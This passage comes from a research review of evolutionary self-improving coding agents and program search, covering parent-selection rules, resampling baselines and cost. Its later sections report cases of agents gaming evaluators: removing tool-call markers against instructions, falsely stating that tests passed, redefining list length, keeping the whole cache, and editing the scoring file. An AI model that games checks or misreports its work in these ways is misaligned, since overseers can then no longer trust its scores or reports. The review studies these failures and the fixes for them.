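| J | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 of 20 and 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |

If the controller used the agents' own results, J's draw would be higher than G's about 73% of the time. With the clades' results, G's draw is higher about 93% of the time, even though G itself scored 10 points lower than J.

However, the four children are also in the draw. G's better child wins about half the time, and G itself only about one time in seven. A childless agent's clade contains only itself, so the controller evaluates each child on its own score. A greedy rule would also have picked the child that scored 60%. The clade counts mainly reduce J's chance of becoming the next parent, which is less than 1% here but would be 9% under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula.

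### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew every agent's true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. In their version, a Gödel machine only ever chooses between its current agent and that agent's newest child, and it can never go back. Everything that happens later descends from the agent it chooses, so that agent's CMP is also the expected result of the whole search. The proof needs several assumptions:

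| Assumption | In practice |
|---|---|
| Only the final agent's performance matters | Reasonable for a search on a benchmark |
| Repeating a test never changes its expected result | Roughly true if the system resets the test environment and the language model stays the same |
| The machine knows how well each agent performs, without testing it | False: a real search has to estimate this from tests, which are expensive |
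| Finding proofs uses none of the budget | False for a real Gödel machine, though the Huxley-Gödel Machine doesn't look for proofs |
| Each new agent costs exactly one unit of a known budget | Only approximately true, since some edits take longer than others |

The theorem also doesn't establish how much harm a wrong estimate does. It shows why knowing CMP would be useful, but doesn't guarantee that a clade's past pass rate is a good enough substitute.

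### Own scores and descendants' scores

Wang and colleagues checked the estimates using the finished family trees from each method. Across all agents with descendants, they calculated the correlation between the highest score among an agent's descendants and the number the method uses to judge parents. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, that number was the agent's own score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it was the clade's pass rate, leaving out the agent itself and the branch that contained its best descendant. The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more tests.

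| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The first two rows are the closest published equivalent to heritability for coding agents, although they concern an agent's best descendant rather than its average child. Better agents tended to have better descendants, but by the weighted figures, an agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. Chance variation in the scores must be part of the reason this relationship is weak.

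The third row is harder to interpret. An agent's own score is available before it has any children, whereas these clade estimates come from finished trees and include results from late in the search. They also exist only for agents with at least two children, because an agent with one child has no results left once its best branch is excluded. The Huxley-Gödel Machine makes more copies of agents whose clades do well, so those clades grow larger. The maximum of a set of noisy scores tends to rise with the number of scores, so the search itself could create part of the correlation. A comparison of own scores and clade estimates for the same agents, using only results available at the time, would be more convincing.

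### Benchmark results and cost

All three methods started from the same agent and had 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 edited the agents and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, two Qwen3-Coder models did these jobs.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Unfinished | 25.4% | 572 |
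| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

After 360 tests on SWE-bench, SICA kept exceeding its language model's input limit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, which would make its lead on Polyglot two tasks as well. With only one result per method, either lead could easily be luck.

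The saving in CPU-hours is much larger, but it probably comes more from scheduling than from the choice of parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new job whenever a processor becomes free, without waiting for other tests to finish. The experiments with all three methods cost about $5,000 in total, far less than a single SWE-bench run of the original Darwin Gödel Machine, though they used different models.

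In a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 tests, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. Wang and colleagues then ran the best agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. On the 207 tasks the search had not used, it solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people. With GPT-5 it solved 48.8%, compared with 48.3% for the best officially checked agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet. Each of these leads over an agent designed by people is a single task, so the system had caught up with good human designs of September 2025.

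### Four pools of four parents

A more direct way to compare parents is to give each one several children by the same procedure. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, did this as part of a larger comparison, which covers four methods of evolving a scaffold: HyperAgents, GEPA, A-Evolve and Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). Each method started from two scaffolds, MiniSWE and OpenAI's Codex. The search could edit MiniSWE's source code, but in Codex it could change only the outer layers, such as prompts, skills and configuration.

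Each combination ran once on τ³-Banking, a set of 97 customer-service tasks for a bank, and once on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. That makes 16 searches, all with GPT-5.4 as the frozen model. The researchers divided the tasks into training, validation and test sets, and the searches never used the test results. Afterwards, the researchers ran each starting agent and each search's final agent eight times on every task. They report *reliability*, the share of all attempts that succeeded, and *coverage*, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts.

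The experiment on parents used four pools, each containing the four final agents for one combination of benchmark and scaffold. Each agent produced three children by A-Evolve's procedure, for a total of 48. A parent's improvement was its three children's average reliability on the test tasks minus its own.

In all four pools, the parent with the highest score was not the one with the best average change in score from parent to children. On the banking tasks, the best average change was −2.0 points for MiniSWE and +19.6 for Codex. On the command-line tasks, it was +4.0 and +1.5 points, respectively. The negative figure means that every MiniSWE parent on the banking tasks had children that scored lower than it on average.

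The researchers also applied the selection rules of HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA to each pool. A random choice would pick the parent with the largest improvement 25% of the time. On the banking tasks, the three rules picked it 17.5% of the time on average for MiniSWE and 8.8% for Codex. On the command-line tasks, they did much better than chance, at 59.5% for MiniSWE and 55.7% for Codex.

Four pools is a small sample. If scores were unrelated to improvement, the top scorer in a pool of four would fail to rank first for improvement three times in four, and this would happen in all four pools about 32% of the time. The measure is also biased against high scorers, because a parent that scores well by luck will seem to have disappointing children, and a parent that already solves most tasks has less room to improve. With only 20 or 27 test tasks per pool, improvements of two to four points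 could be noise, though 19.6 points is probably too large for that.

How well the children score also matters more to a search than how much they improve on their parent. A parent at 40% whose children average 43% is more useful than one at 30% whose children average 38%, even though the second parent's children improve more. The experiment therefore shows that a high score doesn't identify the parent with the most room to improve, but it leaves open whether the top scorers had the best children. It also didn't follow any lineage beyond the first generation, so it can't test CMP. The researchers' own method, Audit-Guided Evolution, still copies the highest scorer and changes only how ties are broken, preferring the agent that does worse than the starting agent on the fewest tasks.

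### Rewarding a model for writing likely parents

In searches that train the language model as they run, the prospect of later use can also shape what the model learns to write. Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026), in *From Search to Signal*, tested this idea with CALM, a system that evolves short programs for problems such as route planning while training the model that writes them. CALM normally bases its rewards on how a new program compares with the best parent in its prompt. The new reward, called search-value credit, is

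reward = valid × admitted × exposure.

The first two terms are 1 or 0, depending on whether the program works and whether the search kept it. Exposure estimates how readily the search would choose the program as a parent. Once the collection has at least ten programs,

exposure = 1.25p + 0.25D,

where p is the program's chance of being picked on its rank. The top program has a p of 0.34 and the tenth 0.034, and anything lower has none. D is its average chance of being picked as a second parent because its description uses different words from the first parent's. An unusual program outside the top ten can therefore still earn something.

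The search can calculate this reward immediately, without testing any descendants. But exposure only predicts whether the search will use a program, and a program that is often chosen as a parent can still have low-scoring descendants. Since p depends on rank, most of the credit still goes to programs with high current scores.

Yuan and colleagues compared six versions on four problems, with seven searches of 2,000 responses for each, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Search-value credit had the best average result on three problems. On the travelling salesman problem, its average tour length was 6.193, compared with 6.222 for a frozen model. The frozen model did best on the fourth problem. Search-value credit had a slightly better average on all four problems than its closest rival, a reward that put extra weight on the best responses in each group, but every 95% confidence interval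 for the difference included zero.

Given the same prompts, models trained with search-value credit produced programs better than the best parent more often than models trained with CALM's usual reward, but less often than models trained with the rival reward. Their searches still ended with results at least as good as those of models trained with the rival reward. This may be because some programs that don't beat their parents are useful later in the search, but the differences are too small to establish this.

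### Delay, cost and old lineages

One objection to judging agents by their descendants is that a new agent has none yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine must first use the agent's own score, so an agent with great potential but a poor score may never be copied. The random draws give such agents some chance, but that chance shrinks as the budget runs out.

In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a language model reads the history of earlier versions and chooses which one to build on. It must also state its reasons, the improvement it expects and what result would prove it wrong. The full system improved agents on several text-based games, but those results don't show how well the model chose which versions to build on.

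The objection about the number of tests applies to some methods more than others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needs no extra tests, because it reuses results that the search has to collect anyway. Deliberate trials of each parent require many tests. In *Beneath the Surface*, testing one parent and its three children eight times on each of 27 banking tasks took 864 attempts, more than the 800 tests the Huxley-Gödel Machine used in a whole search.

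The estimate is a pass rate, so an old lineage does not gain automatically from being large. Its early failures stay in the average and can even put it at a disadvantage. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine was biased towards new agents. Easy tasks finish first, so many agents seemed to solve nearly everything until the results of their harder tests came in. This bias became hard to notice only after an agent had more than 50 tests, but agents in an 800-test search get about 15 each on average.

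A lineage that does well early can still crowd out the others, since it is copied more often and they have fewer chances to produce good results. To measure the overall effect of using clade results to draw parents, researchers could run the Huxley-Gödel Machine several times with clade results and several times with each agent's own results, keeping the testing schedule the same.

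## Whether selection achieves more than resampling and tuning

A better rule for choosing parents is useful only if inheriting from parents helps. A language model gives different answers to the same request, and some are much better than others. A search that asks for 80 agents and keeps the best may therefore find a good one even if no agent inherits anything from another. If so, most of the gain comes from the model, and repeating the same request might achieve as much for the same money. Many edits also change only numbers, which ordinary tuning software can do cheaply.

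A fair test gives every method the same model, prompt, evaluator and budget. Researchers can count the budget in dollars, model calls, tests or hours, and the choice can change the result. For example, counting hours can favor independent attempts, because they can all run at once, while a lineage has to wait for each parent's score.

### The best of N independent attempts

Suppose the scores of independent attempts follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. The best score rises with the number of attempts, although no attempt learns from another:

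| Attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 47.7 |
| 100 | 52.5 |
| 1,000 | 56.2 |

If a system only resampled agents independently, a graph of its best score so far would still climb quickly and then level off, much like the graphs in papers on evolutionary search, so a rising curve is not evidence that inheritance improved the scores.

Inheritance matters more when a solution takes several steps. Suppose a good program needs three changes, and the model has a one in ten chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all three right in a single attempt is one in 1,000, so 80 independent attempts have only about an 8% chance of producing a good program. A search that keeps each correct change and then looks for the next needs 30 attempts on average and has a 99% chance of finishing within 80.

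That advantage depends on an evaluator that gives a higher score after each change. If only the complete program scores, the search has no basis for choosing which copies to keep. The advantage also disappears if the model is good enough at writing the complete program in a single attempt. If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of success, at least one of 80 independent attempts will succeed 98% of the time.

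### Simple baselines at the same cost

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods. Random sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and asks for another batch. Later programs can inherit from earlier ones, but the only selection is for programs that run, since scores don't affect which ones the model sees.

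| Tasks | Budget per task | Evolutionary system | Random sampling did as well or better | Sequential sampling did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten Kaggle competitions | 24 hours | AIDE, designed for such competitions | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten programming-contest problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

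Sequential sampling beat random sampling on four of the mathematical problems and did worse on two, and it did better in seven of the ten competitions. Seeing earlier programs therefore seems to have helped the model, even when they were chosen at random. These results are stronger evidence against elaborate rules for choosing parents than against building on earlier work.

The experiments included only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 per problem. The budget was also small compared with what AlphaEvolve probably used. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, both baselines found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, while AlphaEvolve had found 593. The baselines might fall behind in a longer search, but Gideoni and colleagues don't think so. They cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple pipeline was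 competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

They also found that how people set up a search could matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing 26 circles contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It reached its published record in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On another problem, an uncertainty inequality, every method lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482.

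### Lucky scaffolds

Gideoni and colleagues also compared methods for designing scaffolds that answer questions from the AIME mathematics competition, with GPT-4.1 nano as the frozen model. They tested ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and random sampling of 50 scaffolds. Each method used the 2024 questions to select scaffolds, and the researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

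Every winner's accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two sets. A majority vote, in which the model answers five or ten times and gives its most common answer, lost only about 5%, so the 2025 questions may have been harder, but that may not explain the whole drop. The majority vote also beat every scaffold the searches had chosen. When the researchers retested the scaffolds with ten attempts per question, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from random sampling in any given run.

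Luck can easily produce such a drop. If 50 identical scaffolds each had a 40% chance of answering any question correctly, and each were tested on 90 questions, the best score would average about 52%. An evolutionary search that copied the top scorer would gain nothing, because that scaffold is no better than the others.

The remedy was to measure performance more accurately by retesting the most promising scaffolds before choosing one. Random sampling, which involves no inheritance, then found a scaffold that clearly outperformed the earlier winners and did about as well as a majority vote of ten answers.

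### Fresh starts or more generations

A search can also combine resampling with evolution by running several lineages, each from scratch. With 400 model calls, it could run one lineage for 400 iterations, 20 lineages for 20 iterations each, or 400 independent attempts. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five optimisation tasks in *Evolution or Illusion?*, using many combinations of lineage count and iterations per lineage.

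The best way to divide a budget depended on the strategy, the task and the size of the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one start was the best with forty. A ranking from single runs may therefore not hold for someone who can run more, although this comparison is not at equal budgets, since forty starts use far more than one. On another task, the best number of iterations was well below the number researchers commonly use, and it would have been better to use the budget for the extra iterations on fresh starts.

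Fresh starts help when a search can get stuck early on a poor approach. Suppose a run has a 30% chance of finding a productive approach early and otherwise gets stuck. The chance that at least one of four shorter runs finds one is 76%, provided each run still has time to develop it. EvoTrace's contest runs typically found their best program about halfway through, so there might have been time for a fresh start.

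Oved and colleagues mostly compare ways of running evolutionary search. Yang and Shi point out that the experiments include pure resampling only as a reference curve. The results therefore give reason to distrust rankings from a single budget, but they don't show that lineages are useless.

Yang and Shi also audited 27 systems that use self-evolving code or configurations for recommendation and ranking, such as choosing which products to show a customer. None had run an equal-budget random search or a search that returned to the original version before every edit, and none had reported how much results varied between sessions on a sealed test set. The audit covers one commercial field, so its count can't be applied to the wider literature. AgentGA's experiments, for instance, included a version in which every agent started from scratch.

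### Evolved scaffolds and repeated attempts

A coding agent can also resample after the search, when someone uses it, by making several attempts at a task. This is a form of *test-time scaling*, which means spending more computation on each task to get a better answer. The best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could make several attempts, so a fair comparison would give the starting agent extra attempts too.

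*Beneath the Surface* cites a 2026 study in which a different team, Wang et al., compared scaffold evolution with test-time scaling, using similar amounts of feedback and computation for each. Evolution had no consistent advantage, and its gains carried over to held-out tasks only to a limited extent.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gain from evolving a scaffold into overfitting to the search tasks, test-time scaling, and a remainder, which is the most that could generalise. Overfitting or test-time scaling explained a large share of the gain in many settings. A held-out test can expose overfitting, but it may miss test-time scaling, because an agent that attempts every task three times will probably score higher on new tasks too. Researchers also have to compare the agents' compute use to tell whether the evolved design is better.

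*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) introduces "harness scaling", another way to separate the effect of a better design from that of extra computation. The agent attempts a task, the same language model reads the record of the attempt and revises the scaffold, and the agent tries again. Each task starts with the original scaffold, so nothing carries over between tasks. If harness scaling did as well as evolution with the same computation, the evolved scaffold's value would lie mainly in the extra work it does on each task.

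Some evolved agents outperform repeated attempts by the agent they started from. On the banking tasks in *Beneath the Surface*, the starting MiniSWE agent solved 54.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. An agent evolved by Agentic Harness Engineering solved 56.7% in four attempts, at a lower total cost. With eight attempts each, seven of the eight evolved agents solved more banking tasks than their starting agents, but only three of eight did so on Terminal-Bench 2. The starting agents had already solved nearly 90% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at least once, so there was little room for improvement.

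These figures include tasks that the searches had used, and they leave out the cost of the searches. They also count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, for example by running reliable tests.

### Tuning one program instead of evolving it

EvoTrace shows how much of a mathematical search's gain may come from better values for a program's constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took a program from the middle of a run and asked a language model to pick out the constants worth tuning. A standard tuner then tried 24 combinations of values without changing the program's structure, and the run's own evaluator scored each one. The tuner used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to estimate which settings are likely to score well and tries those next.

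The tuned program reportedly matched or beat the evolutionary run's final best program in 13 of 15 cases. If so, the later part of these searches often achieved no more than a short tuning job could have, even though a language model could rewrite the whole program at every step. The tuner also needs the language model only once, to choose the constants.

Pelleriti and colleagues tuned a program that evolution had already produced. Their result therefore shows little about the first half of the search, which may have found a structure that tuning could not have found. Tuning the starting program, or the best of several independent attempts, would test this. A sensible search might use the language model to find new structures and a tuner to set the constants, so that each program has reasonably good values when it is compared with the others.

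### When lineages outperform resampling

Experiments that remove parts of a search offer some support for evolution. AlphaEvolve did worse when every prompt contained the same starting program, a setup close to resampling. The Darwin Gödel Machine did much worse without its archive, but that version still made each new agent by editing the previous one. None of its weakened versions spent the budget on independent children of the starting agent, so its results don't show whether resampling would do as well.

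*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing repeated prompting with evolution on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. Repeated prompting used all 64 as separate attempts, while evolution used 16 for its first programs and the rest for 12 rounds of four mutations. Repeated prompting improved little after its first few attempts, but evolution kept improving, whether it started from scratch or from an existing program. These scores are from the search set, so they don't establish how large evolution's advantage would be on new data.

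"Lineage Is Memory" also supports inheritance, except on the two tasks where the model already did well without feedback. The simple rule of always editing the best version so far was enough to get the benefit. Yang and Shi used it on five prompt tasks and got higher held-out accuracy than GEPA with less than half the tokens. GEPA did better on Banking77 until they added to their prompt an instruction that GEPA's already contained, to copy facts from the feedback.

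*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compared evolution with a matched amount of resampling when language models write software tests. The tests were scored by how many deliberately broken programs they detected. Resampling scored higher in all 12 combinations of two Qwen models, two groups of tasks and three random seeds, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. It also scored higher on held-out task detection and archive task coverage, which count tasks instead of broken programs.

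The search's own scores also overstated evolution's gain in all 12 combinations, which may explain the difference from the mobile-network study. A test generator often has no reliable way to determine the correct output. Feedback can therefore lead a lineage towards tests that score well but find few real faults, a mistake that independent attempts don't build on.

Lineages should do better than resampling when a solution has many parts, each part raises the score, and feedback contains facts the model doesn't know. In Yang and Shi's experiments, for example, each round can add a few of the hidden names of support queues to the prompt, and later prompts keep them. Resampling should do well when the model can write a good solution in one attempt, or when the scores are too noisy or misleading to identify good parents. A task that favors lineages may therefore favor resampling once a stronger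 model is used.

### Self-improvement without task scores

An agent could also accumulate changes without any benchmark score to guide it. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tested this in November 2026 with a method called Explore-then-Integrate, or ELITE. Each generation has four steps:

1. A language model reads the current agent's code and the history of earlier changes, and proposes several improvements that address specific weaknesses.
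2. It makes each improvement in a separate copy of the same parent. Ordinary scripts then reject copies that don't compile, lack a required interface or change forbidden files.
3. The model compares the remaining copies and decides which changes would work together. It looks for changes that overlap, conflict, seem incomplete or add needless complexity.
4. It writes a compatible set of changes into a new copy of the parent. If this copy passes further checks that it can start and use its tools, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

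No copy attempts a benchmark task during the search. The resulting agent combines parts of several siblings, which a language model chooses and rewrites to fit together.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the starting agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long. Their leads over ELITE are less than one task and less than two tasks, respectively. If those two systems also used these 60 tasks to choose their agents, luck would have inflated their scores slightly, whereas ELITE never selected agents by score. Without further changes, ELITE's agent averaged 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot.

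In this setting, most of the gain did not depend on choosing agents by task score. In Price equation terms, almost all of the improvement came through transmission, because the model's edits tended to make offspring better than their parents. A rise of more than 25 points is hard to explain unless the model could often recognise a useful change by reading the code.

ELITE still has inheritance and two kinds of selection. The model selects changes by its own judgement, and the scripts remove agents that don't work. When Ren and colleagues removed the validity checks, performance collapsed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run shows why such checks matter. About half of the children in that run still worked and could edit code. If a single lineage accepted every child at that rate, its chance of surviving ten generations would be about one in 800.

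The result weakens the case for expensive benchmark tests more than the case for lineages. It doesn't show how much a single round of proposals would have achieved, or whether ELITE would work on a task where good changes are hard to recognise from the code. For example, a new packing of circles may look no better than the old one until a program adds up the radii.

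## Variants that score well by exploiting the evaluator

ELITE didn't need task scores because a language model judged each change by reading the code. Most of the other systems copy any variant that scores well, even one that does so by exploiting the evaluator. In the invented laboratory, agent E scored 20 out of 20 by switching off the tests, and the controller can't distinguish that result from 20 real repairs.

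The longer a search runs, the more likely it is to find a rare way to exploit the evaluator. If each edit has a 1 in 200 chance of producing an exploit, a run of 80 edits has a 33% chance of producing at least one, and a run of 1,000 has a 99% chance. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring variant may then return one that exploits the evaluator, even if no other variant inherits the exploit.

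### How one inflated score spreads

Inheritance lets the trick take over the search as well as its final result. Suppose E is a child of D, and the controller chooses parents by the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Chance of becoming the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0 | 7% |
| B | 45% | 1 | 11% |
| C | 25% | 0 | 4% |
| D | 55% | 1 | 18% |
| E | 100% | 0 | 59% |

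If E's first child keeps the trick, it also scores 100%, and E and its child together have a 68% chance of supplying the next parent. A second such child raises the lineage's chance to about three quarters, even though E's own weight falls with each child. A rule that always picked the top scorer would choose from E's lineage every time.

The trick also stops selection from improving anything else in that lineage, because a child of E still scores 100% whether it can repair more bugs than E or none at all.

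Researchers encountered this problem long before language models wrote the mutations. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected dozens of anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, simulated creatures selected for speed grew into tall towers that fell over. In another, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, which gave it and every other program in its population a perfect score.

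### Agents that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar case when Zhang and colleagues used it to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). When the conversation history was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

The evaluator used special markers to detect made-up tool calls. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code added the markers to the record. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator flagged that text as an imitated tool call.

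Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each. It earned up to 1 point for avoiding invented results. If it avoided them completely, it could earn up to 1 more point for using tools in every call to the model. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks.

In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 made legitimate but incomplete progress, reaching 1.67, the score an agent would get for two perfect tasks and one worth a single point. Its ancestors had first improved how they logged tool use. They then tried several ways of handling invented tool results, such as deleting a supposed result from the text when no tool had run.

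Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits, but Zhang and colleagues found that it hadn't solved the problem, and they published the edit that hid this. The edit, which produced the perfect score, replaced the markers the evaluator looked for with a different record format, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but its text would no longer contain the markers.

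The agents could not see the checking functions in this run. Zhang and colleagues say that exploitation was more frequent when agents could see them, but give no figures. Hiding the functions did not protect the markers, which were in code that the agents could edit. The evaluator depended on evidence supplied by the agent it was judging. A record of tool calls kept outside the agent's code would have been harder to remove.

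Agent 114's perfect score would have given it little advantage over agent 96 in being chosen as a parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection formula flattens out at high scores, so the two agents would have had almost the same weight before either had children. But a search that returned its highest-scoring agent would have returned agent 114.

### AlphaEvolve's mathematical verifiers

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes instead of genuine solutions. Some verifiers checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Others used unreliable answers from cheap language models.

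Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function

f(x) = −sin²(100πx)

is exactly zero at every one of those points, so it passes. Everywhere between them it is negative.

In search mode, a numerical search that keeps whatever scores best will tend to exploit any gap in the evaluator that raises the score, even if no code in the program targets that gap. Later programs start from the best construction so far, so they can inherit an invalid construction without inheriting any code from the program that found it.

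*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a case in which one mathematician found that AlphaEvolve's program had created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but when a Python evaluator calls `len()` on a list, the list's type determines the result. The evaluator could therefore count a list of 8 points as having a length of 500.

The study calls exploiting the evaluator a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. The 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, but the study doesn't count how many involved exploitation. One participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. Participants seldom read the programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long. They mostly judged progress from the score chart, the mathematical objects the programs produced and pictures of those objects. A picture would show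 at once that a result had 8 points instead of the claimed 500, but it might not show that a function dipped below zero between closely spaced points.

### A cache policy that kept everything

The evaluator's flaw can also be a missing check. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory that language models use. A model stores intermediate results for every token, or piece of text, in its prompt, and this store, called the KV cache, can take up as much memory as the model itself. The evolved programs selected which tokens' results to keep, and the evaluator measured how well the model answered questions about long texts using only those results.

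In one run, a mutation to a program for compressing a model's cache removed the code that cut the list of tokens down to the permitted number. The program then kept the whole cache, so the model answered well and the program received a high score. The evaluator had measured the quality of the answers without checking whether the program had compressed the cache.

### Harmony Harness and its perfect score

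In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved agents that write secure code. In one benchmark, SecRepoBench, an agent fills in a missing part of a real C or C++ project. The evaluator runs ordinary tests to check that the code works and a sample attack to check that it is secure. The starting agent passed both checks on 46.7% of the 30 search tasks.

In one version of the search, the model that proposed changes could read the evaluator's raw error output. The search accepted any child whose pass rate on the ordinary tests did not fall. The reported scores were 100% for working code, for security and for both together. Yu and colleagues read the records of the winning agent's work and found that its code was not secure. They don't explain how the code got past the sample attacks.

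They blame the acceptance rule, because it relied on scores from the same tasks the proposing model was trying to do better on. But this version also changed what the model could read, and the rule they describe didn't use the security score. The raw error output may therefore have mattered more than the rule. A run that changed only one of the two would help settle this.

The agents could not tamper with the evaluator in that run. To test what would happen if they could, Yu and colleagues removed the isolated container and the system that restored the scoring files. The agent tampered directly with the file that calculated the scores, and the reported scores were 100% on every measure.

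The original Darwin Gödel Machine code, run on the same tasks, repeatedly produced children with assumptions about the search set written into them. One child treated every bug as a read past the end of a block of memory in code that decodes text. Another assumed that every bug was a write past the end of a block and carried a series of fixes for such bugs. A third expected one particular mistake in allocating memory. Each assumption was right often enough for the search to accept the child.

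These child agents are a borderline case. Their repairs could be genuine when they guessed right, and the evaluator scored them correctly on those tasks. Their behavior is therefore closer to ordinary overfitting than to removing markers. But by assuming the answer, they still found a way to score well without learning to diagnose bugs.

### Whether the model, chance or selection is responsible

A language model may write an exploit to raise the score, or an edit may introduce one by accident. Either way, selection can then spread it. The cases differ in how much deliberate exploitation, accident and selection seem to have contributed.

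The redefined list is hard to explain as an accident, as is the agent going directly to the scoring file. The cache policy looks accidental, since the mutation only removed a few characters. The programs in Lehman and colleagues' collection came from searches without language models, so chance and selection alone can produce such exploits.

The agent may have removed the markers to exploit the evaluator or just to tidy the code. A comment in the new code describes it as a structured format to replace text markers, and programmers often make changes like that. But the agent had instructions to leave the markers alone. Agents exploited the evaluator more often when they could see the scoring code, which suggests that the models sometimes used what they read there, but without figures it is hard to know how often.

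A simple model shows how the causes combine. Let x be the share of variants with an exploit, and suppose the controller copies them w times as often as honest ones. The share of parents with the exploit is

y = wx / (wx + 1 − x).

If a child of such a parent keeps the exploit with probability r, and a child of an honest parent acquires it with probability m, the share in the next generation is

x′ = ry + m(1 − y).

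Suppose m is 2%, the first population is honest and each generation replaces the last. After five generations, the result depends heavily on inheritance and selection:

| Conditions | Share of variants with the exploit |
|---|---|
| Children don't inherit it, so every child has the same 2% chance | 2% |
| Children keep it 95% of the time, and the controller picks parents at random | 9% |
| Children keep it 95% of the time, and the controller copies exploiters three times as often | 65% |

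Researchers could measure these quantities in a real search by counting new exploits among the children of parents that don't exploit the evaluator, checking how many children of exploiters inherit the exploit, and running a control that picks parents at random.

Most published cases are single occurrences. Zhang and colleagues describe one agent that removed the markers, and don't say whether it had children. The redefined list came from one program in one user's experiment, and the cache policy came from one mutation. Yu and colleagues describe one winning agent with a perfect score but don't trace when its lineage acquired the exploit.

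The hard-coded assumptions come closest to showing that an exploit spread. They appeared in three children, and Yu and colleagues blame them for the search's security gains not carrying over to unfamiliar tasks. But the three children made different assumptions, which suggests that the search kept producing such code afresh. Finding the same assumption in a parent and its descendants would be better evidence of inheritance. None of these cases clearly shows an exploit passing through several generations, although it is likely to happen, since code is copied from parent to child.

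### Stricter evaluators and protected files

The most direct remedy is to fix the loophole in the evaluator. Poudel and colleagues made their evaluator check each program's output before scoring it. A policy that chooses individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number, without repeats or positions outside the prompt. The evaluator treats any other output as invalid, so the program gets no credit even if its answers are good.

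The rule is looser for policies that keep whole blocks of tokens, because the number kept has to fit the block size. For these policies, the rule relies on the code that selects the blocks to respect the limit. If a mutation could change that code, the old problem might return in a new form.

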